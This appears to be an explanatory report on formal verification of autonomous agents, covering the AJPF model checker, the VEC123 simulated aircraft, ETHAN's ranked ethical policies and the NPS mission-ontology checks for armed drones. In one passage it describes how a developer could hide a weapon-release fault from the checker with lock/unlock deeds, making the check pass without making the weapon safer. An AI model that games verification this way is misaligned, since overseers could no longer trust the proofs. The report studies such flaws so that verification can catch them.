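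The inputs come from an environment model, also written in Java. *Practical Verification* describes how to build one. The verifier goes through the agent's program, lists every perception that could affect it, and has the model supply all combinations of them. *Practical Verification* calls this an over-approximation because some of the combinations could never occur in reality. A proof that covers all the combinations also covers the real ones, but a counterexample may be a false alarm that depends on an impossible combination. The verifier can then make the program handle that combination anyway, or exclude it and add the exclusion to the list of assumptions.

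Whenever the environment model has a choice, JPF takes one option and saves the others for later. It follows the run until the program ends or reaches a state it has already visited, then backtracks to the most recent choice with an untried option. If no untried options remain and the automaton has accepted no run, the property holds in every run of the model. If the automaton accepts a run, AJPF stops and prints it. If the search runs out of time or memory, or reaches a depth limit the user has set, finding no error does not prove that the property holds.

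### The simulated aircraft VEC123

Webster and colleagues applied all this to VEC123, a civil unmanned aircraft that existed only in a flight simulator. Its agent, the Executive, gets information from seven subsystems and makes the decisions a pilot would make, while a flight control system flies the aircraft.

| Subsystem | What the Executive learns from it |
|---|---|
| Air traffic control link | Clearances and instructions |
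| Detect-and-avoid sensor | Nearby aircraft that pose a hazard |
| Environment reports | Bad weather, closed airspace, changed aerodrome rules |
| Fuel | The fuel level |
| Navigation | The aircraft's position |
| Route planner | A route, given the position, destination and fuel |
| Vehicle | The health of the aircraft and its flight phase |

A mission has up to eleven flight phases. The aircraft waits at the ramp, taxis, holds short of the runway, lines up, is ready for take-off, takes off, cruises, approaches, lands and taxis to the ramp at its destination. The eleventh phase, emergency avoidance, interrupts the flight when another aircraft comes too close.

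If all seven subsystems could send messages at any time, the checker would have to consider 5,040 possible orders for just one message from each. Webster and colleagues had the Executive poll the subsystems in turn instead. This keeps the agent from being overloaded with messages and reduces the number of states, but a subsystem can't report anything until it is polled. The Executive polls the detect-and-avoid sensor only while the aircraft is cruising or avoiding another aircraft. On a weapon built this way, a cease-fire order would also have to wait for a poll, and the proof would not show how long because AJPF's formulas don't measure time.

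#### The 23 properties

Eight of the 23 properties come from the Rules of the Air, with the 500-foot rule counted twice because it has two versions. The other fifteen concern airmanship, meaning the things a competent pilot does that are not written in any rule. Webster and colleagues collected these by interviewing experts. Anyone verifying a military system would need similar interviews, since ROE also leave a great deal to professional training.

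Seven of the airmanship properties require the pilot to "pay attention" to something, such as fuel, position or air traffic control. Each becomes a formula of this kind:

```
□◇ B polled(fuel)
```

The formula means that at every point in the run, the agent will later believe that it has polled the fuel system. This ensures repeated polling only because the program keeps deleting the belief `polled(fuel)`. Otherwise, one poll at the start of the flight would satisfy the formula forever. The formula also doesn't require the agent to do anything with the answer, so it captures only a fairly weak notion of attention.

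Three more are the fuel checks that have the same form as the weapons clause. Another concerns notices that airspace has closed, and has a weak and a strong version. The weak version requires the agent to eventually believe that it has started a diversion, while the strong one requires it to ask the planner for a new route, receive one and order the planner to carry it out. The strong version is much better evidence, because a programming error could make the agent believe it had started a diversion when it hadn't.

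The mission-completion property would need rethinking before anyone used it on a weapon, because a military commander would want an agent that can abandon an attack. The property requires the Executive to keep the goal until it believes the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues concede that this is strict, since the agent may not give up even when it concludes the goal is impossible.

### The property that turned out to be false

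Webster and colleagues checked the Executive with AJPF after it had flown in the simulator. Most, but not all, of the properties held. The paper describes one failure in detail. It involved a seemingly routine requirement that once the Executive has a belief about its fuel level, it should eventually delete that belief.

```
□(B fuel(level, L, N) → ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))
```

Here `L` is the amount of fuel and `N` is the number of the fuel message. If an old reading stays in the database when a new one is added, the agent holds two beliefs about its fuel level. It might use the wrong one and approve a route for which it has too little fuel.

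AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. It had visited 28 states without backtracking, so the fault lay on the first path it tried. Webster and colleagues then repeated the check in a "verbose" mode that prints everything the agent believes at each stage. In the state where the error appeared, the database contained `fuel(level,200,2)`, which means that the second fuel message gave the level as 200 litres. The aircraft was waiting at the ramp, and its location and destination were both Sumburgh, an airport in Shetland, so the flight was over.

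The counterexample pointed to the plans for approach and landing, but those plans deleted their fuel reading correctly. A counterexample shows where a rule fails but not why, so Webster and colleagues went through the whole program to find the cause. The Executive received a fuel reading before taxiing out, before the approach, and before taxiing to the ramp after landing, but it deleted only two of the three. The missing deletion belonged at the start of the mission, a whole flight before the state in the counterexample.

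The repair added one deed, `-fuel(level,F,N)`, to the plan that runs after the planner has supplied a taxi route. The second check finished the next day.

| | Faulty program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Property violated | No errors |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| New states | 28 | 365 |
| Returns to a known state | 1 | 261 |
| Backtracks | 0 | 625 |

The successful check took about twenty times as long as the failed one because JPF had to complete the whole search to prove compliance, but could stop the failed check at the first bad run. The layers are also slow, as JPF executed about 4.6 million Java instructions for every new state.

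The simulated flights had missed the fault because VEC123 always carried enough fuel, so it never mattered which reading the agent used. Webster and colleagues think a simulation might have exposed it if the aircraft had been close to Sumburgh without enough fuel to land, but somebody would have had to think of that scenario first. For a weapon, the equivalent of an old fuel reading is an old authorisation, or an old report that no hospital is near. A verifier should write a deletion property for every belief that can go out of date.

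### SPIN and AJPF on the same rules

Two hours is a long time to check one property of a small agent, and faster model checkers exist. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues compared AJPF with SPIN, a general-purpose model checker whose models are written in Promela. They used an earlier, simpler civil aircraft and three Rules of the Air: turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on, make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and do not taxi without permission. The first two rules can conflict.

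Both versions of the aircraft satisfied all three rules. SPIN took milliseconds per rule, and AJPF took "minutes and hours". The aircraft study gives no state counts, but Dennis and colleagues report some for a different program, in which two robots find and burn rubbish on a five-by-five grid. They checked one property with AJPF and compared the result with earlier work on the same scenario.

| Tool | States | Time | States per second |
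|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 333,413 | 65 seconds | About 5,100 |
| JPF, earlier agent checker | 236,946 | 18 hours | About 3.7 |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | About 0.7 |

AJPF visited by far the fewest states but took about 500 times as long as SPIN. The comparison is rough because JPF had changed between the two studies and the robots' program had to be translated from another agent language. Dennis and colleagues nevertheless call SPIN "vastly superior" in efficiency.

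AJPF has the advantage of checking the agent's own code. SPIN checks a Promela model, so somebody must also show that the model matches the software on the aircraft, and show it again after every change. Promela also has no constructs for beliefs or intentions, which makes complicated agents awkward to write in it. A sensible developer might use SPIN on early designs and AJPF on the program that will run on the aircraft.

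Webster and colleagues also tested the checker itself in the 2011 study. They removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation, so that an aircraft meeting another near an aerodrome would start to turn right to avoid it and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on rule. Planting a known error like this takes little effort and shows that the formula and the environment model can catch at least that kind of mistake.

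They then made the agent respond to what the other pilot seemed to intend. If the other aircraft seemed about to turn left, the agent would turn left too, since turning right would make a collision more likely. This breaks the head-on rule as written, so they replaced its formula with three, one for each of the other pilot's possible intentions, and the agent satisfied them all. They defend the change as good airmanship, which is reasonable for a demonstration. With ROE, however, an engineer who rewrites a formula to suit the program's new behaviour has changed an order, and needs the approval of whoever issued it.

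### An authorisation withdrawn at the wrong moment

The obvious plan for the invented weapons clause puts all three of its conditions in the guard:

```
+!engage(o1) : {B hostile_military(o1), B authorised(o1), B clear(o1)}
    <- arm(o1), release(o1);
```

Suppose that the agent polls for information at the start of each cycle and deletes any of the three beliefs that the poll does not renew. Each input can be present or absent, so the environment model has eight branches at every poll. In seven of them the guard fails and the plan does not start. In the eighth, the agent arms the weapon and polls again, which opens another eight branches. One of them is a counterexample:

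| Step | Result of the poll | What the agent does | The formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three inputs present | `arm(o1)` | Holds |
| 2 | Authorisation gone, the other two present | `release(o1)` | Violated |

In the Gwendolen programs that Dennis and colleagues describe, the guard only determines whether the plan can start. Later deeds have no conditions of their own, so withdrawing authorisation does not remove `release(o1)` once it is on the stack. The plan still looks right to most readers because the guard contains every condition in the rule. A tester would find the fault only by withdrawing authorisation in the short interval between arming and release.

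The repair makes the release a separate goal, with a guard of its own:

```
+!engage(o1) : {B hostile_military(o1), B authorised(o1), B clear(o1)}
    <- arm(o1), +!fire(o1);

+!fire(o1) : {B hostile_military(o1), B authorised(o1), B clear(o1)}
    <- release(o1), report(o1);

+!fire(o1) : {¬B authorised(o1)} <- disarm(o1);
```

Two more plans like the last one cover the loss of the other beliefs. The agent now tests all three conditions in the same cycle as the release, and the branch that used to violate the formula ends with the weapon disarmed. The `report` deed prevents the false alarm that a lingering release would otherwise cause.

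A developer could also make the counterexample disappear without making the weapon safer. Gwendolen has two deeds, `lock` and `unlock`, that make the agent treat everything between them as one indivisible step. Placing them around `arm` and `release` could hide the withdrawal of authorisation from the check, although arming a real weapon takes time and the order to withdraw could still arrive during it. Worse, the program might fail to delete `authorised(o1)` when authorisation is withdrawn. The agent would then fire on a stale belief, and the formula would still hold because it refers only to the agent's beliefs.

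AJPF's property language offers a remedy for the stale belief. Besides the operators for beliefs, goals and actions, it has an operator P for what is true in the environment model:

```
□(A release(o1) → P authorised(o1))
```

This version fails if the agent fires on an authorisation that the environment no longer supplies. Both this version and the original are worth checking for every condition that someone outside the agent can change. Even then, a commander might withdraw authorisation after the final poll but before the agent fires. No change to the plan can eliminate that gap, so the developer has to measure it on the real hardware and tell the commander how long it is.

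### State explosion

With eight branches at every poll, ten polls produce just over a billion possible sequences. Checking them is usually still feasible because the agent can hold only eight combinations of the three beliefs, and most of the sequences lead back to states that JPF has already explored.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects in the model, a problem called state explosion. Two objects need six inputs, which give 64 branches at each poll. Ten objects need thirty, which give just over a billion. Each branch leaves the agent with a different set of beliefs, so recognising old states doesn't help. Dennis and colleagues measured the same pattern when they added agents to simulated auctions and contract negotiations. The number of states also depends on the property being checked, and in one of their negotiations it ranged from 79 to 294.

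Verifiers have several ways of keeping the numbers down, and most of them leave something out of the check.

| Choice | What the check may then miss |
|---|---|
| Poll the subsystems in a fixed order | Trouble caused by messages arriving in another order, if the real system allows it |
| Reduce a measurement to a yes-or-no belief | Any rule about the measurement itself, such as a minimum distance |
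| Rule out combinations of inputs | Everything the agent would do if one of them occurred after all |
| Treat a stretch of code as indivisible | Interference from other processes during that stretch |
| Tell JPF to ignore a variable when comparing states | Behaviour that depends on the variable |
| Test the property only at the end of each reasoning cycle | A violation that begins and ends within one cycle |
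| Include one or two objects instead of ten | Confusion that arises only among several |

Some of these are safe when used with care. A counter that only gathers statistics makes every state look new, so telling JPF to ignore it can save a lot of work. But if the counter records how many weapons remain, ignoring it could make JPF miss the runs that matter.

Checking each agent separately can also reduce the work of verifying a system with several agents. *Practical Verification* does this with two rescue robots, one that searches for buried people and one that lifts rubble. The model checker proves that the searcher sends a message whenever it believes it has found somebody, and that the lifter, once it receives such a message, eventually believes that the person is free. If every message arrives, these results together imply that a find by the searcher leads the lifter to believe it has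 freed the person, so the checker never has to explore the two programs in combination. For a reconnaissance drone and an armed one, the same argument would depend on the radio link, which an enemy would try to jam. Safety rules should therefore hold even when messages are lost, and only the rules about completing the task should depend on their arrival.

### AJPF since 2011

The run times above date from 2011 and 2012, so they don't show how fast a check runs today. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2011 that JPF had already become much faster. The tool's function had changed less by October 2022, when *An Abstract Architecture* described it as an exhaustive check of the code that the agent will run in operation. The check runs before deployment, so it does not slow the agent down.

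According to the 2011 description, AJPF can check only a single program on a single machine, so a system spread over several vehicles must first be combined into one program. The property language does not cover one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs. Webster and colleagues point out that a civil aviation regulator could not accept AJPF's results until the tool itself had gone through a formal qualification process, because an error in the checker could let a faulty agent pass.

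### What to ask for

Somebody who receives a report that an agent "has been formally verified" should ask for four things before giving it any weight.

- The exact version of the program, including its interpreter, and confirmation that the same code will run on the weapon. One deed separated the VEC123 program that failed the fuel property from the one that passed. If a contractor has rewritten the agent in another language for the final hardware, the proof is about a different program.
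- The list of properties, as the files that went into the tool. Typeset formulas can contain misprints. In a longer report on the 2011 aircraft, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, print the taxi rule with a stray "not", so that an aircraft believing it is taxiing must lack the belief that it has clearance. The list should also include the checks that ought to fail, such as the one that the agent never fires.
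- The environment model, with every input, every value it can take and every combination left out. The state printed for VEC123 shows 200 litres of fuel, and a careful reader would want to know whether any branch supplied less.
- The log of a completed search for each property, showing that the tool ran out of untried options before it ran out of time, memory or permitted depth. If the developers repaired the program along the way, they need new logs for all the properties, since a repair for one rule can break another.

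## Ranking rules when every option breaks one

A program can obey a prohibition in every run only if it always has a compliant option, and in an emergency it may have none. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a civil unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Turning left would take the unmanned aircraft over the runway lights, and turning right would take it towards an airport worker who has strayed onto the airfield.

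If the verifier writes a formula that forbids every risk of collision, no program can pass the check. Arkin's governor, which vetoes forbidden actions, doesn't help either, because blocking all three options here would leave an aircraft without brakes rolling straight ahead. A human pilot would pick the least bad option, and people expect pilots to break the Rules of the Air if that saves lives. In 2013 the Liverpool group built ETHAN, an agent that does something similar by ranking its rules and breaking the least serious one.

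### The ETHAN agent

ETHAN, an extension of Gwendolen, normally uses its ordinary plans, which its designers assume are ethical and already verified against the Rules of the Air. It uses the ranking only when no ordinary plan applies or when one it tried hasn't worked. It then asks a separate planner for new plans, each labeled with the principles it might violate, and uses the ranking to choose among them. The planner has no access to the ranking, which would be convenient for classified ROE. Instead of a real planner, the prototype used answers that the programmers had written in advance for each scenario.

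The principles exist at two levels. The abstract ones are, from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft itself, and do not damage property. What counts as a violation depends on the context. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground and nobody when it is in the air. For each flight phase, the programmer therefore lists concrete outcomes and gives each a rank:

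```
E(context, outcome, rank)
```

A higher number means a more serious violation. The resulting list is the agent's ethical policy. Dennis and colleagues assume the aircraft operates only in civilian contexts, so the policy contains nothing about combatants, military objectives or the protection of troops.

### When one plan is better than another

Plan 1 is more ethical than plan 2 if either of these conditions holds:

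1. Plan 2 violates a principle more serious than any that plan 1 violates.
2. At some rank, plan 1 violates fewer principles than plan 2, and the two plans violate equally many at every more serious rank.

The agent counts each plan's violations at the most serious rank and prefers the plan with fewer. If there is a tie, it moves down a rank and counts again. If neither plan beats the other, they are equally ethical. (As printed, the paper's first condition compares plan 2 with itself, evidently by mistake, so nothing could satisfy it.)

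In the low-fuel scenario, for example, the aircraft receives a fuel alert and cannot find a safe landing site, so the planner returns three unsafe ones. Each cross marks a principle that landing at that site would violate.

| Landing site | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | 500-foot rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | | × | × | × | × |
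| Field with people | × | | | × | |
| Empty public road | | × | | × | |

The agent first rules out the field with people because only that site has a rank 5 violation. The other two sites tie at rank 4. At rank 3, the field with power lines has one violation and the road has none, so the agent lands on the road.

Adding up the ranks would also have favoured the road here, with a total of 6 against 7 and 10. But a landing that endangered people and violated nothing else would total 5 and be chosen over the road. ETHAN's method rules this out, since no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more serious one.

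Because the ranking is strict, the agent ignores how badly a plan violates a principle, so a field with one person in it counts the same as a field with fifty. It also ignores probability. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that ranking methods of this kind assume the outcome of each action is certain. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting somebody would therefore rank as worse than certain damage to a power line that supplies a hospital. Their own method evaluates each possible outcome of an action in hindsight, checking whether another action would have been less likely to violate the principle. It then picks the action with the lowest probability of leading to that kind of regret.

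The result also depends on how finely someone divides the principles. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) notes that ETHAN treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate matters, though both concern safety, and that nobody has settled what should count as a single principle. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) retells the landing-site case using only the four abstract principles. The power lines and the road then both count as damage to property, so the two sites tie and the earlier reason for preferring the road no longer applies.

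### What the model checker proved

The 2013 proofs cover a third scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft keeps approaching. All of the agent's ordinary plans would turn it right again, so it requests different plans from the planner.

| Plan | What it may violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The turn-right rule (φ1) | 2 |
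| Return to base | No collisions with aircraft (φ4) | 4 |
| Emergency landing | The 500-foot rule (φ2), no collisions with objects on the ground (φ3), no collisions with aircraft (φ4) | 2, 3, 4 |

The agent turns left first. If the intruder matches that turn too, it returns to base. In the environment model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so AJPF explored runs in which each plan succeeded and runs in which it failed. Dennis and colleagues proved four formulas:

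```
□(B concern(φ1) → B others_violate([φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4]))
□(B concern(φ2) → B others_violate([φ2, φ3, φ4]))
□(B concern(φ3) → B others_violate([φ3, φ4]))
□(B concern(φ4) → B others_violate([φ4]))
```

Here `concern(φ)` means the selected plan violates φ, and `others_violate` means every untried plan violates at least one principle on the list. Together, the formulas mean that the agent violates a principle only if every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

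These four formulas don't cover the tie-break. Suppose a faulty agent in the low-fuel scenario chose the field with power lines. Both of the other sites have a violation of rank 4 or higher, so formulas of this pattern would all hold, even though the road was better. Dennis and colleagues write that further, similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. A reviewer should ask to see these properties. For the low-fuel case, one would be that the agent never selects the field with power lines while the road is available and untried.

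The proofs also depend on the planner's labels. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the extended version of the work, therefore says that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". Under the closed-world assumption, the agent treats a plan without a label as harmless. In the brake-failure scenario, for example, runway lights stand on both sides of the runway, but only the left turn carries the label for hitting them. The missing label does not affect the choice, because the right turn already carries the more serious label for endangering a person. If the planner had missed the person instead, the agent would have turned right.

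### A ranking printed backwards

For the brake-failure scenario, the 2013 paper gives the ranks in opposite orders in its text and its program listing.

| Outcome | Rank in the text | Rank in the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Collision with airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Collision with people | 3 | 2 |
| Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

Under the ranks in the text, the agent turns left, because the worst that can happen is damage to some lights. The agent would continue straight toward the manned aircraft under the ranks in the listing, because doing so violates only a principle of rank 1, while both turns violate one of rank 4.

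This may well be a misprint, because the paper reports that the agent turned left, and the listing for the head-on scenario numbers its ranks in the same direction as the text. But an agent with the reversed ranks would still fully obey its policy. If the verifier took the order of the principles from the program, all the formulas would hold, and a report that the agent always chose the most ethical plan under its policy would be true.

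If the verifier instead took the rules' ranking from the text, the check would fail, because the agent would risk hitting a manned aircraft when two plans it had not tried would avoid that risk. The formulas should therefore come from the approved policy, not from the code.

A second, less obvious mismatch concerns damage to the aircraft. The abstract policy ranks it as more serious than damage to property, but the brake-failure text and the low-fuel scenario both rank it as least serious, below damage to airport hardware and power lines. The change is probably an improvement, as most people would rather lose a drone than a power line. Still, a regulator who approved the abstract policy would get a different ranking, and none of the published formulas compares the abstract policy with the scenarios.

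### A robot that predicts outcomes

ETHAN must be given a list of what each plan might violate. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a component that works this out by simulation. The component follows an earlier design by Winfield and colleagues, in which a robot simulates each available action before moving and scores the result for itself and for any people nearby. In one version, safety scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but it may bump into somebody to stop them from walking into the hole.

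Winfield and colleagues had tested the design on small robots, some of which stood in for people. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot always diverted it. When two did, the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

The 2015 version ranks people above the robot, and then ranks outcomes by severity. Dennis and colleagues placed a robot using this version on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk towards it. Using AJPF, they proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. They did prove that if the robot can always find a safe path to a person it believes to be in danger, that person does not fall in.

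They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never fell into the hole, but the second fell in about 72% of the time. This happened because the robot always began by going to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between the robot and the second human.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the decision component by itself. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. They used AJPF to prove that the component chooses an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole only if it predicts the same of every other action. So the component always follows its ranking, even though the robot usually lets the second person fall. Dennis and colleagues attribute much of the 72% figure to the crude grid, but the underlying weakness is general. The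 component judges one action at a time, so it cannot recognise that a harmless move now will leave it with only bad options later. An armed drone could obey a perfect ranking at every step and still fly into a position where it had no good option.

A successor system built from two humanoid robots shows how quickly verification can become more demanding. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test policy and had the model checker vary how the available tasks compared under each law.

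| Tasks to choose from | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Bremner and colleagues stopped their first check with three tasks when it had not finished after a week. They completed the check only after assuming that if task A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Without that assumption, the checker also found runs in which the preferences formed a cycle and the robot chose nothing. ETHAN's check needed much less computation because the three plans had fixed labels and only their success varied.

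### Who sets the ranking, and who checks it

*Formal Raising* (2026) sums up ETHAN's proofs as showing that the agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". The usual proposal for specifying that policy is to ask the stakeholders, meaning the people who own, regulate or live with the system, and have them approve the result.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a careful procedure in which developers derive rules from general principles, work with experts and stakeholders to find conflicts, and add exceptions until no conflicts remain. The finished rules never require the system to do two incompatible things at once. This is useful, but an aircraft without brakes may still have no harmless option.

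Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that sign-off is not enough, and they base the argument on a mistake of their own. They had programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which a bad effect may be acceptable as a side effect of a good action but never as the means to a good end. They gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity.

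In a later simulation, a fire broke out at night, and people could not see to leave unless the lights were on. The lights were a bad effect that now served as the means to a good end, so the program ruled them out and the people in the house did not evacuate.

Each entry in that policy looks reasonable, and most stakeholders would probably have approved it. The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix it, although Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on. They conclude that verifiers should check both that the program follows its policy, as in the ETHAN formulas, and that the policy gives the right answer in particular scenarios where people agree on what that is.

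They did the second kind of check for an emergency landing with four possible sites: the three from the low-fuel case and an empty field. The model checker tried every combination of sites and checked that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available, and similarly for the other sites. Someone with no training in logic can judge whether that property is right. For the brake failure, a similar check that the aircraft never heads for the manned aircraft when it could turn left would catch the reversed ranks, even if the verifier had copied all the other formulas from the program.

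For a military system, a commander and a lawyer could write such a list of cases, with the answers, before seeing the program. The list would cover only the situations they thought of. They would also need to see any numerical thresholds, because these can affect priorities too. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for danger to the robot would make it more likely to protect itself, even if the order of the laws stayed the same.

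Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* lists who counts as a stakeholder among the open questions. With ROE, the commander has the authority to decide. The civilians in the area have the most to lose and won't be consulted, so the ranking must not be able to override the law that protects them.

### Weapons can usually hold fire

A weapon can nearly always comply with every prohibition by not firing, so most decisions to attack, unlike the failed-brakes case, don't require a ranking. Adding one can be dangerous. If a programmer ranked harm to friendly troops (5) as worse than harm to civilians (4), the agent would attack civilians if doing so protected the troops. IHL forbids this, but the ETHAN formulas would still hold in every run.

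Legal prohibitions should therefore stay outside the ranking, as strict properties that hold even in emergencies. The program should first discard every plan that violates one, then rank the rest. "Hold fire" must always be among the plans, since an agent that picks the best available option will pick an unlawful attack if it has no other option.

ETHAN's mechanism for moving on to the next plan when one fails also needs rethinking. Trying something riskier makes sense when a left turn fails to avoid a collision, but after a failed attack, the same mechanism would lead the agent to a second attack with more serious violations, and then perhaps a third. The formulas allow this because they compare the chosen plan only with untried ones. An armed agent should need new authorisation before each attack.

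A ranking is more useful when holding fire can also cause harm. For example, if an armed drone does nothing while the convoy it is protecting is under attack, people may die. A policy could rank the lawful responses, such as a warning, a shot to disable a vehicle or an attack on the gunmen, but it could not make an unlawful response acceptable. Bremner and colleagues mention a robot, built by Bringsjord and colleagues to guard a prisoner of war, that has to choose whether to hit back when attacked. That choice is easier than the drone's if only the robot is at risk.

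Some military research uses weights instead of ranks. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon whose ROE require a target classifier with at least 88% accuracy. It includes situations where protecting one's own forces is a prominent concern and the ethical stakes are also high. The paper suggests that an autonomous system could derive the weights for such considerations itself. A commander would then approve a calculation method without knowing what priorities it would produce, and a verifier would have no fixed policy to check.

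The closest military counterpart to ETHAN's emergencies is a damaged aircraft carrying bombs. It has to come down somewhere, and it could drop the bombs over farmland first, land with them at a crowded base, or ditch where the enemy could recover them. A missile in flight whose target turns out to be a hospital raises the same problem, because it must also land somewhere. ETHAN's method suits these cases, but somebody would have to write a new policy for them, with ranks for explosions at the base and the loss of secret equipment.

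That policy would also have to handle overlapping contexts. ETHAN assumes that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. A damaged military aircraft, however, may be making an emergency landing while under fire. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. If one principle is ranked only in one context and another only in a different context, the agent cannot tell which is worse to violate. For an armed aircraft, the developers should find every such pair of principles before deployment and have the commander rank the two.

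## Checking a military mission plan before launch

The Liverpool proofs cover an agent's program, which can stay the same from one flight to the next. Armed forces write a new plan for every mission, and a bad plan can break the rules even when the software that follows it has no faults. The Ethical Control project at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), a US Navy university, checks the plan. According to NPS's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, the project aims to give commanders confidence that distant robots will follow their orders and do nothing forbidden. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report funded by the missile maker Raytheon, describes the method and four naval scenarios.

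### A mission as a graph of goals

The project uses a design from the 1990s that copies the division of work aboard a ship. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, describe its three levels of control. The execution level carries out commands such as "left rudder 30 degrees", as junior crew members would. The tactical level runs longer routines, such as searching an area. The strategic level decides what to do next, as the commander would. Brutzman and colleagues think most ethical decisions belong at the strategic level, which is the level the check covers.

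A strategic plan is a flow diagram in which every box is a goal with three exits. The robot takes the success exit when it has achieved the goal, and the failure exit only when the failure is irrecoverable. If an engine doesn't start at the first attempt, for example, the robot stays in the box because the goal is still under way. It takes the third exit when it recognises that continuing would soon breach a constraint, for example by entering a no-fly zone or acting without a required permission.

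The researchers added the third exit in the early 2010s, when they realised that larger robots would need ethical constraints. It is separate because a robot often has to act differently after a near-breach than after a failure. A drone that loses its target might search again, but one that finds a hospital beside the target should pull back. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) also allows the exit when a goal runs out of time or the robot can't tell whether it has succeeded.

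### From orders to a checkable plan

The translation goes as follows:

1. Analysts draw the mission as a diagram and decide where each exit leads.
2. They write it in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which has twelve types of goal, including search, rendezvous, patrol and attack. AVCL calls the third exit "exception".
3. A program compares the file with a formal description of what an AVCL file may contain. This catches typing errors, missing fields and impossible numbers.
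4. Another program converts the file into three-part statements. One of them records which goal a mission starts with:

```
:PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense  meo:startsWith  :PSMD11.0
```

5. A reasoner, which is software that draws logical conclusions, compares these statements with the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology is a set of definitions and rules about how things relate. This one requires, for example, that a mission start with exactly one goal.
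6. Analysts run queries on the result, much as they would on a database.
7. They run the mission in a simulator.

A commander must also be able to read the plan. Brutzman (2020) proposes in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* that an officer should be able to say that they understand the mission and that their own team could carry it out. If they can't, the plan probably needs rewriting anyway.

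ROE enter the plan as conditions for a goal's success or failure, as time limits, or as constraints such as safe zones. Nobody translates the text of the ROE into formulas. Human leaders confirm that the plan includes the right rules, a step the 2020 report compares to an audit. The software may therefore detect that a plan contradicts itself, but it can't detect that the analysts forgot a rule.

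### What the queries can prove

Brutzman and colleagues list three results that the ontology supports:

- The assigned vehicles can perform the mission's goals.
- No possible execution of the mission has a vehicle failing to comply with a constraint.
- At least some executions might achieve the goals.

The last check guards against a plan that is safe only because it can never succeed. The other two depend on what someone has entered about which goals each vehicle can execute and which constraints it can identify. If someone wrongly lists a drone as able to recognise a hospital ship, the proof will still succeed.

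The reasoner can't by itself enforce the capability rules, which allow a vehicle to perform a mission only if it can accomplish every goal and identify every constraint. In the list of rules that Brutzman presented in September 2020, both have the note "Cannot be expressed in DL", where DL is description logic, the logic behind the ontology. A query has to check them instead, by looking for a goal or constraint that the vehicle's entry lacks. *Reasoning and querying examples using Protégé tool with transformed AVCL missions* (Blais and Brutzman, 2020) gives simpler examples, such as finding the first goal or listing which goals follow which. A reviewer should ask to see the capability queries and their output.

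### Pirates attack a merchant ship

In the project's counter-piracy scenario, an armed drone must protect a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. The plan, Brutzman's *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml* (2019), has 49 goals. The drone finds the ship and tracks it from outside small-arms range. On new orders it moves closer, photographs every vessel and classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. A human commander must then approve the classifications at goal 32.3. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) labels this approval as required to authorise lethal force.

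| Goal | On success | On failure | On exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.3 Commander approves classifications | Start warnings | Go back to tracking | Return for recovery |
| 35.1 Are the pirates retreating? | Go back to tracking | Go to 35.2 | Return for recovery |
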